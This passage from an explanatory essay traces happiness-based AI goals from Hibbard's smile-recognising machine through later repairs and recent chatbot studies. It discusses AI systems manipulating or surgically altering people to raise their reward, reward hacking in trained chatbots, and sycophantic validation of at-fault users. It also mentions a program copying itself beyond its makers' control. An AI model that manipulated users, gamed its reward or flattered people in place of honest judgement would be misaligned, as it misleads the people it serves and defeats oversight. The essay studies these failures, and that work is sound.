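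The psychologist Kent Berridge reread the records and doubted that B-19 had enjoyed himself much. Gizmodo reports that Berridge found no record of B-19 saying the current felt great, and thought it odd that real pleasure would need renewing so often. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, he says the current made B-19 strongly sexually aroused. Arousal is partly a desire for something more, which would explain why B-19 kept pressing.

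Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it. Wanting is the pull towards the next cigarette, and liking is the pleasure of smoking it, which a heavy smoker may hardly feel. The two usually go together, but they depend on partly different brain systems. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) traces wanting to a large, widely distributed system and liking to a smaller set of hotspots. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* adds that several brain regions researchers once thought produced pleasure turned out not to.

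Pleasure is also rare when surgeons stimulate the brain for other purposes. *The origin of pleasant sensations* reviewed 10,106 stimulations in 329 patients with epilepsy and found that 13 produced pleasant sensations, while 111 produced negative emotions. The surgeons were looking for the source of seizures, so a deliberate search for pleasure would presumably produce it more often.

A machine told to make people happy might measure pleasure by how eagerly people seek more of it. It could then fill the world with people like a woman described in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. She had an electrode for chronic pain and found that turning it up felt erotic. She spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger that worked the control. Gizmodo's account of what seems to be the same case adds that she felt guilty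 and anxious during the stimulation. A hedonist who would welcome a blissful world has no reason to welcome this one, because its people would be driven by craving.

Another case in Nautilus is more favourable to induced pleasure. A 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety disappeared and he broke into a huge smile. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him near normal on both.

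The next day he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up so he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and told him that people need room for their moods to rise and fall. Synofzik and two colleagues (2012) later wrote that raising someone's happiness in this way is not necessarily unethical, but that nobody had shown it would benefit the patient, and that the operation was risky and expensive. A powerful machine might overcome these practical objections.

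The man's request is also hard to interpret. He had felt the higher setting and described it clearly, so he had better grounds than we do for judging whether it was worth wanting. But the electrode acted on the system that produces wanting, so it might have caused his wish for more current. A desire theorist would have to decide whether such a wish counts, as with Parfit's drug.

The objection to permanent bliss is mainly about what the pleasure replaces. Few people object to brain stimulation when it relieves suffering, even though the relief is produced artificially. In 2003 Helen Mayberg, a neurologist, and Andres Lozano, a surgeon, stimulated the brain of a woman whose severe depression had not responded to any other treatment. She felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring, and it vanished when they switched off the current. Patients who improved could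 return to their families and their work, whereas the people in permanent bliss have nothing to return to.

### Whether the machine cares only about happiness

In the mailing-list argument that followed Yudkowsky's draft chapter, Robin Lee Powell told Hibbard that his machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that not all happiness is drug-induced ecstasy, and that the machine should look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction. Powell replied that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

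Hibbard then said that most people would not recognise someone with a permanently stimulated brain as satisfied with life. They recognise satisfaction in people who are active, have love and meaningful work, and share curious conversation, and the machine would learn to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge that he wanted to maximise pleasure. It also moves him far from hedonism, because the things he mentions could all appear on an objective list of what makes a life go well. The machine would still have to recognise these things by their outward signs, and a busy social life can be as misleading a sign as a smile.

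Hibbard also asked why the machine would do something that people clearly did not want, since it would understand them as well as Powell did. Powell answered that he would not do it because he cared about what people say they want, while the machine cared only about making them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

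Powell's objection still stands despite this reply. Suppose a man tells the machine not to operate on his brain. Powell sees this as a reason to leave him alone, but Hibbard's machine treats it as evidence that he is unhappy about the plan today, and it can weigh one unhappy day against fifty satisfied years. If he wakes up grateful, the machine counts his gratitude in favour of the operation. Hibbard thought that a strong enough sympathy for people would produce a moral system, though he accepted that the machine might need other motives. Respect for refusals is a plausible one, because it would protect people even when the machine was right about what would make them happy.

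### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has examined how trying to give a machine human values could turn out worse than not trying. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he calls an almost successful attempt a near miss. The fixed smile fits this description because the machine keeps people alive and attends closely to their faces, and fails only to account for how they feel.

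Tomasik's first example is a machine that has a perfect description of human values but, because of an error, gives it a minus sign, and so brings about whatever people think worst. He hopes this is unrealistic, but people do make such mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn a colleague that an email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm, but this one helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

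How bad a reversed goal would be depends on what the goal rewards and penalizes. If a machine gets +1 for each smile and nothing for anything else, reversing the sign makes it avoid smiles, and a world without people would get the highest possible score. The household robot also gets −1 for each frown, so with the sign reversed it would try to make its owner frown. Hibbard's 2006 version gave unhappiness more weight than happiness to help the worst off, so with its sign reversed it would work hardest at making people miserable.

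In Tomasik's second example, people ask a machine to create as many happy creatures as possible. The machine gets the design of a happy mind slightly wrong and fills the universe with minds that suffer from something like depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind than in the first example, because the machine isn't trying to cause any, but the number of minds could be enormous. Even a correct idea of happiness might not prevent all suffering. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that a machine that valued happiness highly enough might accept suffering as a side effect of building a happy world quickly.

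Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve that rises and then falls. If nobody tries to give machines human values, the risk is close to zero, because a paperclip machine's goal is far from those values. If people succeed completely, the risk is zero. It is highest somewhere in between, so progress towards human values does not always make the result safer.

Tomasik points out that the curve leaves out every other source of suffering. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might run simulations containing creatures in agony if the results were useful, since it would have no reason not to. A machine that had learned most human values might at least avoid torture. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on which would cause more suffering overall.

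Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, go further and argue that such risks are about as probable as extinction. Nobody can check this estimate against past cases. Tomasik's examples show that an outcome worse than extinction is possible and that a goal that refers to living people can make it more likely. How likely it is depends partly on which mistakes engineers would catch while the machine was still weak. They would probably notice a reversed sign in the goal on the first day, because the robot would try to make its owner frown. They could go years without noticing that a robot kept its owner smiling but did not register the owner's misery.

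## Attempts to repair the goal

Hibbard revised his design several times between 2004 and 2015, and other researchers have since proposed similar goals. A repair has to address both problems Yudkowsky raised. The machine may learn an idea of happiness that differs from people's, and even with the right idea, it may produce happy reactions by altering people instead of improving their lives.

### A recogniser that keeps learning

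In the 2001 column, engineers would train a recogniser once and then fix it as the machine's values. Hibbard replaced this with two layers of learning in a 2004 conference paper. One layer learns what counts as happiness and is rewarded when people agree with its classifications. The other learns how to behave and is rewarded for happiness as the first layer currently defines it.

Suppose the household robot draws a smiling face on a paper plate and counts it as a smile, and its owner says that a plate can't be happy. The recogniser loses reward and changes its rule, so the plate no longer earns the robot any reward. Under the 2001 design, the robot would have kept earning +1 for the plate forever.

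Hibbard also wrote, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), that biology and prosthetic machinery would offer new ways to modify humans, so a machine would have to keep relearning how they express happiness. By 2006 he no longer defended the column as a blueprint. He told Yudkowsky that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it, though he saw no chance of that. He also thought that nobody could prove a machine would stay friendly forever, so a design that was "more likely" to work was about the best anyone could offer.

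Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. The recognising layer must somehow detect when people agree with it, and whatever method it uses can go wrong as the smile detector did. His example of tiny loudspeakers repeating "Yes! Good job!" illustrated this failure. A third layer to check the recognition of agreement would have the same problem.

He was right that more layers do not remove the problem, but continued learning still lets people correct mistakes that nobody foresaw, such as the paper plate, as long as they notice them while the machine is weak enough to correct.

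Continued learning does less to control how the machine causes happiness. Suppose the robot recognises agreement perfectly and counts only living people who really say yes. The owner's answers still set the definition of happiness, and the robot's behaving layer gets more reward when that definition is broad. The robot could therefore manufacture agreement by persuading its owner that an evening of staring at the television is happiness, and then be rewarded for every such evening. It could also frighten the owner into agreeing, as the humanoids in Williamson's story frightened Underhill.

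### The six conditions

Hibbard complained in June 2006 that the smiley-face example attacked a weak version of his idea. In an email to Yudkowsky he listed six conditions that a fair test should include:

| Condition | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| The machine recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning as humans evolve | Counting pictures or dolls as happy people, or overlooking people whose bodies have changed |
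| It gives dead people the most unhappy value | Killing unhappy people to improve the score |
| It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives no motive simply to change their number | Multiplying people to raise a total |
| It weights unhappiness more than happiness | Neglecting a miserable few to please everyone else |
| It models each person and what makes that person happy in the long term | Pandering to immediate pleasure |
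| It models how people affect one another's happiness | Pleasing one person in ways that hurt others |

Counting the dead repairs the fault that Hibbard had seen in averages from the start. In the earlier example of four people who rate their happiness at 8, 8, 8 and 2, if the fourth person dies but still counts, at 0, the average falls from 6.5 to 6 instead of rising. But the machine can still raise the average by adding happy people. Adding a fifth person at 10 to the original four would raise it from 6.5 to 7.2. In his later book, Hibbard prevents this by scoring only the people who are alive when the machine starts to act.

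The extra weight on unhappiness came from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would want its rules to favour the worst off. Hibbard worried that a machine applying this strictly might spend all its effort on one person whom nothing could console. In his later book, he compromises by passing each person's score, between 0 and 1, through a function that rises more and more slowly before adding the scores up. If the function is a square root, for example, raising one person from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.1 to the sum, while raising another from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03. The machine then has more reason to help the unhappy person but still some reason to help the other.

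Yudkowsky suggested new wording for the first condition and dismissed the rest as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That was unfair to some of them, because anyone who gives a machine such a goal has to decide how to count the dead. But only one condition concerns the machine's concept of happiness, and it states the result Hibbard wanted without giving a method for achieving it. The other five don't limit how the machine produces happiness. A machine could meet all of them and still operate on everyone's brain, as long as the people it operated on afterwards showed what others recognise as lasting satisfaction.

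### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard later conceded in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that his first proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". In that passage he quotes the 2001 column and credits Hutter and Dewey with describing the problem, but does not mention the smiley faces.

A machine needs great learning ability to learn human values accurately, but a machine with that ability is dangerous until it has learned them. Hibbard's new design therefore divides the work between two agents. The first observes the world and builds a model of it, but never acts. To learn how people respond to a machine, it studies records of their conversations with many simpler programs. Each program talks to only one person and never to the other programs, so none learns enough about society to manipulate it. Once the model is accurate enough,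 the second agent uses it to act.

The acting agent asks a simulation of each person inside the model how much, from 0 to 1, they value this future, rather than using a smile detector. The simulation may give different answers, so the design averages them, weighted by their probability. If the simulated owner would say 0.8 with a probability of 70% and 0.6 with a probability of 30%, the future is worth 0.74 to the owner.

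Hibbard preferred this to a written list of values because people describe their own values badly. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. Many of the men readily gave reasons for choosing it.

In the first version of his formula, the value of a possible future to one person is

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

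where d is the person, z′ is the possible future, and h_d(z′) is what the person goes through in it. The part in front, u_d(z′), specifies the judge, who is the same person as they will be in that future. This leaves the machine free to choose a future in which it has altered the judge. Hibbard's remedy changes one symbol:

u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))

Here z_m is the history of the modelled world up to when the acting agent starts work. The person goes through the same events, but the judge is now the person as they are today.

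The household robot shows the difference. Suppose it can choose among three futures, with these invented ratings:

| What the robot does | Rating by the future owner | Rating by the present owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooks well and tells jokes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Operates on the owner's brain | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Coaxes the owner through two years of cello lessons | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the first formula, the robot operates on its owner because the altered owner will be delighted. With the second, it cooks, because the future owner no longer supplies the score and the robot gains nothing by making that owner easier to please.

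The design is also better at identifying what counts as happiness. Any reasonable simulation of a person would rate a planet covered in molecular smiley faces near 0, even if the training data didn't include that case.

This repair depends on the accuracy of the simulation, however. Hibbard compares it to a long-married couple who can finish each other's sentences. Couples learn to do this from the situations they share, but a very capable machine would ask its simulated people about futures unlike anything the real people had experienced. The model of a whole person would then face the same distribution shift as the smile detector. A poor simulation might approve of an operation that the real person would have refused.

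### A tour of the future

A person of today can't live in a future before judging it, so the machine in Hibbard's design builds an interactive display, with sound, of a short period at the end of that future. The simulated person explores the display and then rates the future. Hibbard admits that people would judge a future less accurately by seeing it than by living in it, but he thinks they would collectively give low ratings to any catastrophe they saw.

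This brings back the problem of inferring happiness from its outward signs. A visitor who tours the future has to work out how its inhabitants feel, presumably from their faces and what they say. Someone whose smile the machine has fixed in place could seem happy, at least on a short visit. Hibbard wants the display to be immersive and to include senses besides sight, which would help, but the visitor still would not feel another person's pain.

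The machine also supplies the software for the tour. Even if the software is completely honest, a search for the highest rating can select futures whose harms the tour misses. Suppose the machine compares a million futures. A hundred of them are splendid, and 100,000 contain a terrible harm but would otherwise look just as good. If the tour exposes the harm in 99% of the harmful futures, the other 1,000 receive the top rating along with the 100 splendid ones. A machine that picks at random from these 1,100 futures has a 10 in 11 chance of picking a terrible one.

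In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, gave the name "siren worlds" to futures that look wonderful to whoever inspects them but are terrible to live in. Asking billions of simulated people to inspect a future, rather than one person, helps only if they notice different things. They will all miss a harm that none of them is shown.

### When people's values change

The present owner's low rating also rules out the cello lessons, although the owner would later have been glad of them. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by values that humanity had outgrown, and asked whether anyone would want today's world run by the prejudices of past centuries. So the machine has to relearn people's values from time to time.

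Relearning creates a dilemma, which Hibbard works through in his eighth chapter. If the robot knows that next year's owner will supply next year's score, it again has a reason to change the owner. If it plans only by today's values, it has a reason to prevent the relearning, because a robot with next year's values would stop serving today's.

His answer is to use the updated values but give no credit for actions that make people easier to please. For each action, the machine compares two ratings of the events that followed it:

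δ = rating by people as they are later − rating by people as they were just before the action

The events are the same in both ratings, so δ measures only how far the judges have changed. The action scores 0 if δ fails a test, for which Hibbard offers three options. The strictest requires that δ is never above 0 at any later time. A looser one requires only that the average δ is not above 0. The third multiplies each δ by the number of steps since the action and requires that the sum is not above 0, so lasting changes matter more. Suppose δ is −0.2, then 0, then +0.1. The action fails the strictest test, passes the average test, and fails the third because −0.2 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.1 = +0.1.

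With the ratings in the table, the brain operation has a δ of 0.95 and scores 0, as it should. But the cello lessons, with a δ of 0.5, also score 0. The test treats teaching and surgery alike because both leave the owner more pleased with the result than the earlier owner would have been. In 2005 Hibbard hoped and expected that machines would reduce xenophobia, because it makes people so unhappy. The test could also block this, because people who lose a prejudice against their neighbours will usually rate life among them more highly than before, and the machine that helped them would score 0.

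The test also does not establish what caused a change. If the owner comes to love jazz through a friend, ratings of musical evenings rise, and the robot may lose its credit for something harmless it did earlier. Hibbard did not claim to have proved that his machine would keep following its designers' intentions as it developed. He proposed that engineers estimate the probability of failure and reduce it as far as they can.

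### Whose judgement should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the same choice more generally. In its mathematical model, a person's state of mind determines how they rate whatever the AI does, and the AI can change that state of mind. The designer has to decide which state of mind supplies the ratings. The paper compares eight ways of deciding and finds faults in all of them.

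In one of its examples, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system uses Bob's rating at the time of each exposure, the total is 0 after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that looks at least three steps ahead therefore converts him. Hibbard's 2001 machine worked in much the same way, because it took its reward from people's reactions as they occurred.

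Judging everything by Bob's initial state of mind is close to Hibbard's remedy. Carroll and colleagues also put in this category Tom Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering, in which a machine interferes with the process that determines its reward. With this approach, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when it first learns his values, it will keep supplying them, and if he later drifts away from them, it will win him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Relearning his values may not free him, because by then he will say he wants to stay as he is.

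Judging by initial values can also make someone miserable. In an example the paper adapts from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he hates it. He rates every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved. The goal began as human happiness, and Hibbard changed the judge so that the machine could not fake it, but a machine of this kind might disregard real unhappiness.

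Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. Only a system that looks ahead gains from converting Bob, which is an argument for short-sighted systems. But a misleading headline brings a click at once and reduces the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it and one that plans further ahead may not. According to the paper, avoiding such clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer planning.

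Several of the remaining choices compare the person with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Under these, the robot would not be to blame when its owner discovers jazz through a friend, because that change would have happened anyway. One version forbids the system to alter that development at all, which rules out helpful teaching as well as manipulation. Another allows influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. This would protect the owner from the brain operation, because the present owner objects to it. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction.

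The paper's most important observation for Hibbard's δ is that good and bad influence can produce the same ratings. Bob's change looks like manipulation when the story is about conspiracy theories, but another story with identical ratings can make the influence seem welcome. So no formula that uses only the ratings before and after can reliably distinguish the cello teacher from the surgeon. People usually distinguish them by asking how the change happened, for example whether the owner agreed to it, heard the truth and could have stopped. A design would have to represent those facts as well.

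Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. This is encouraging for a machine that aims to help acceptably, but less so for one that searches for the highest possible score, because few human helpers search that hard.

### Rewards from measurements

A recent proposal relies less on human judgement. David Silver, who then led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, set it out in the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains, they want AI systems to improve by acting in the world and learning from the results, instead of relying mainly on human knowledge. Rewards would come from measured consequences. For example, a health assistant might earn a reward when its user's sleep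 improves.

A single measurement would be a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton let the user correct the goal. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes how the system gradually adds some measurements to its reward and drops others as the user gives feedback.

Suppose the household robot takes its reward from a wristband that records hours of sleep, and it starts putting sedatives in the owner's soup. The owner complains of feeling groggy, so alertness at noon is added to the reward. Correcting the reward through feedback is an advantage over a fixed goal, and measured sleep is harder to confuse with something else than a smile is. But the design has the same structure as Hibbard's two layers. The owner's feedback determines which measurements count, just as people's agreement determined what counted as happiness, and in each case the AI can influence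 that judgment. If the robot could persuade its owner not to complain, it would have no reason to stop using sedatives.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the safety of reinforcement learning systems, replied to Silver and Sutton in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that such systems could become superhuman, but argues that their plan would not make the systems safe. He writes that researchers already knew the plan's flaws in 2011.

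Byrnes accepts that engineers can usually correct a bad reward today. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game collected points by driving in circles while on fire, instead of following the course. Engineers can reward progress around the course instead and run the program again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". He expects it to fail catastrophically in the end because the correction comes after the act. That is too late if the program has already copied itself out of its makers' control or rewritten its own reward. It would also be too late after the brain operation, because the owner would then give excellent feedback.

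Byrnes adds that a system may not pursue its reward even if the reward is right. A machine that plans ahead has to choose before it receives the reward, so it relies on a learned estimate of how good each plan is, and that estimate can be wrong about plans the machine has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they judge taking it to be a bad plan, and so never find out how good it would feel. This is usually welcome in people, but in a machine it means that an engineer who has written the perfect reward still can't be sure what the machine will try to do.

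Some readers thought the danger was less certain. One suggested that companies may have to solve reward gaming before they can build extremely capable systems, in which case the tools would exist by the time they were needed. Another expected fixes to work in every case people test and then fail in extreme ones. Byrnes himself thought the debugging loop would keep working for the language models of the time. His argument is about future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, as Hibbard's machine would.

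*Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a different objection to Silver and Sutton. It accepts that machines need to learn from what happens, but argues that a theory built around reward leaves out learning from other people through language. When someone tells the robot with the wristband "Don't drug my soup", they give it a reason to stop, but a machine that treats everything as feedback on its reward will treat the request as one more number to improve. Powell had made much the same objection to Hibbard's machine.

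In the discussion under his essay, Byrnes described a kind of reward that might deal with the fixed smile directly. Many people would turn down the fame of solving a great mathematical problem if someone had secretly given them the answer. On his account, human social instincts respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what happens, so admiration under false pretences loses much of its appeal. A machine with this kind of reward might gain nothing from a smile it knew it had forced. Byrnes guesses that some such solution exists, partly because some very intelligent and ambitious people have good values, but he says that neither he nor anyone else has a plan for one yet.

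## Systems trained on expressions and reported satisfaction

Since 2018, researchers have built small systems that learn from people's smiles, laughter and cheerful words, and OpenAI has trained a chatbot on its users' approval. Nobody has built Hibbard's machine, but these systems show what can happen when a sign of happiness becomes a reward, at least when the system can only draw, talk or play a simple game.

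### Drawings that make people smile

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used smiles to improve Sketch RNN, a program that draws sketches. It had learned from a large collection of people's drawings, but many of its sketches of rhinoceroses looked like scribbles. The researchers showed its sketches to 28 people on a web page and recorded their faces by webcam. An expression detector scored each reaction for emotions such as contentment, amusement and sadness, relative to that person's usual expression.

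Sketch RNN makes each drawing from a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained one network to predict people's facial reactions from these numbers, and a second network to change the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The detector and the first network together did the job of Hibbard's simple machine, and the second network did the job of his complex one.

The drawings got better. In a test with 76 users, the new sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the old ones. In a second test, 79 users compared pairs of sketches and chose the new program's 2,843 times and the old program's 1,770 times. The second test matters more because it didn't rely on facial expressions, so it could have shown that the program had learned to raise smiles without drawing any better.

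The smiles were still often misleading. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own faces on the screen, and one user smiled broadly at a scribble. These smiles did little harm because the program controlled only 128 numbers and could do nothing to get more of them. If it had also controlled the layout of the web page, it might have got more smiles by enlarging the webcam picture than by improving its drawings.

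The paper claims that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express will be less likely to act against human interests. Hibbard made much the same claim in 2001, but the paper cites neither him nor his critics. The experiment can't test the claim because its program draws crabs and cats, which gives it few ways to act against human interests.

### Chatbots rewarded for cheerful replies

A year later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, rewarded chatbots when people laughed, measured by counting "ha"s, or typed long or cheerful replies. The chatbots also earned points for asking questions, regardless of how the user felt. The researchers trained the chatbots on a fixed record of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, then paid 90 people to talk to the new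 chatbots and rate them.

Chatbots that simply maximised the reward learned to increase the parts of it that did not depend on the user. They asked a question in every turn and made every reply as long as the software allowed. One asked, "where did you say to me?"

The researchers' remedy was a penalty for talking differently from the language model that each chatbot started as. The chatbot then maximises

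(average reward)/c − D

where D, called the KL divergence, measures how far its choice of words has moved from the original model's, and c is a number that sets how much the reward counts. If a chatbot always gives the same reply, D is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the original model would have given that reply. Suppose that c is 1. A polite answer that the original model would give one time in ten costs 2.3 points. A garbled one that it would give one time in a million costs 13.8, so the garbled answer is worth giving only if it earns at least 11.5 points more.

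With the penalty, the chatbots used plausible language and became more polite, cheerful and supportive. People rated them higher than the chatbots without it. Compared with the original model, which had no training on rewards, they got more positive reactions from users, a sign of enjoyment, but no better ratings for quality. Jaques and colleagues thought this was because their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good.

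They also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, always with the penalty. People rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including these two:

| What the chatbot was rewarded for | Quality | Empathy | Total of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's replies | 2.47 | 3.23 | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | 2.29 | 2.60 | 14.71 |
| Users' manual votes | 2.14 | 2.42 | 13.00 |
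| The user's laughter | 1.96 | 3.20 | 12.98 |

The differences in quality are small compared with the uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.4 on each score. Laughter was a poor training signal partly because it was rare. Votes were also rare, because people found voting a chore. The researchers concluded that a system can learn more from feelings that people express without being asked. This lends some support to Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn from expressions that people produce anyway.

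### Using a face as evidence

Most of these systems were built to increase a person's reaction, whereas *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the reaction as evidence about what the person wanted.

The researchers built a simple game in which a bus moves around a grid. It gains 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people watched the bus play, and the researchers paid them in proportion to its score so that they would want it to do well. They told the watchers that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a program would learn from them. A network then learned to estimate, from the watchers' face and head movements, whether the bus had just gained 6 points, lost 1 or lost 5.

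In a preliminary test of live learning, ten new people watched a bus that started with no information about which objects were good. It used their reactions to update its estimate and steered towards whatever currently seemed best. In nine of the ten sessions, it scored better than a bus moving at random. The network also transferred to a task in which a robot arm sorted cans from other rubbish. From people's faces, it ranked eight of the robot's attempts in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

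If a passing clown made the watcher laugh, the bus might wrongly conclude that roadblocks are good. But it would have no reason to send for the clown, because it plans to collect the objects it believes are valuable, and it values a smile only as information. The mother with the feverish child treats a smile in the same way.

The approach still depends on reading the face correctly, and Cui and colleagues noted that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. When six of the researchers tried to rank the objects from the recordings, only one did clearly better than chance. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of Hibbard's problem, which is that no correct labels exist for a good life. The researchers could label every reaction with the right answer because they had paid the watchers to want a particular outcome.

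### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

By 2025 researchers could use a language model to simulate users' reactions, without webcams or paid volunteers. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at the Chinese company Tencent on the emotions of simulated users. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator estimates how the reply made the user feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

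The researchers started with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 500 scenarios about topics such as exam stress and quarrels. On a test of emotional support, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of much larger commercial models. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in despair (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. The model's math and programming ability hardly changed.

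The test used the same kind of simulated user as the training, and by default the same language model played it in both. A high score therefore shows that the training worked, but is much weaker evidence about real people. An earlier study found that the emotion score agreed well with established psychological questionnaires, but as with hotel ratings, that agreement may not last once a system is trained to raise the score.

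Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score by fixed steps from the user's personality, goals and conversation. They argue that this helps prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A checkable procedure is useful, but in mathematics a verifiable reward means that a program can compare an answer with the correct one, while here the score rests only on the simulator's assessment. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic conversation "inherently non-verifiable" because no reply is uniquely correct.

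Wang and colleagues checked for one kind of reward hacking and found that the best models did not succeed simply by writing more. They also found that the chatbot used praise and deep empathy much more often as training went on, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. They count this as a success because they regard advice and analysis as shortcuts that the reward stopped the chatbot from exploiting. But a chatbot that had learned to make people feel better without helping them would also offer plenty of praise and little advice. In the chatbot's favour, the little advice it gave improved the simulated user's mood, whereas advice had lowered it at the start of training.

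### Whether the successors found reward hacking

Several research groups have since trained chatbots with similar rewards, and some of their designs guard against easy points. *PERM* (2026) scores each reply in three ways and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so a chatbot can't make up for failing in one respect by excelling in the others. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.43. PERM also penalises padding. *MICA* (2026) rewards the chatbot for how much each reply reduces the simulated user's unmet needs, so it earns little for a poor reply to someone who already feels fine. *EIBench* (2026) instructs its simulated user not to let "a single nice line" greatly reduce its anger or raise its trust.

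These precautions show which shortcuts the designers expected. Some researchers also reported problems they had observed. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that reinforcement learning can make a chatbot's replies more repetitive. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that its model's score rose from 14.77 to 72.57 on the paper's own test, but that the model reached good outcomes by roundabout routes and handled complex situations badly. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) explicitly reports reward hacking in a related task, naming the emotions that people show. The scoring gave points for matching the right words and did not deduct any for synonyms, so the model listed many emotion words. The researchers fixed this by penalizing length.

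These faults are fairly easy to see in the output. It is harder to spot a reply that pleases the user and reads well but is bad for them. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Can You Break RLVER?* that tests of such chatbots assume honest and cooperative users, but real people sometimes press a chatbot to approve of them no matter what they have done.

### A lower bar for everyone

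RLVER's imaginary users include people like this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that 24.6% of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot can't see this wish, but it gets a higher reward for satisfying it.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained the same model several times, changing only the share of these validation-seeking users, from none to half. They then gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged 500 of the posters to be at fault and 500 not. Two other language models classified each answer by whether it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault on their part. On a sample of 150 answers, these classifications agreed well with those of two human readers.

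Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the people who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers did not change this figure. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

Some posts ended by asking the chatbot to say honestly if the poster was in the wrong, but this made almost no difference. Across the models trained with a quarter or a half validation-seekers, the share of at-fault posters the chatbot cleared rose by an average of 11 percentage points when they asked for honesty and 13 points when they didn't.

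One might suppose that the training had damaged the model's judgement of who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two measures from the theory of signal detection:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

H is the share of blameless people the model clears, and F is the share of at-fault people it clears. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d′ shows how well the model separates the two groups, and c shows how high its threshold is for clearing anyone.

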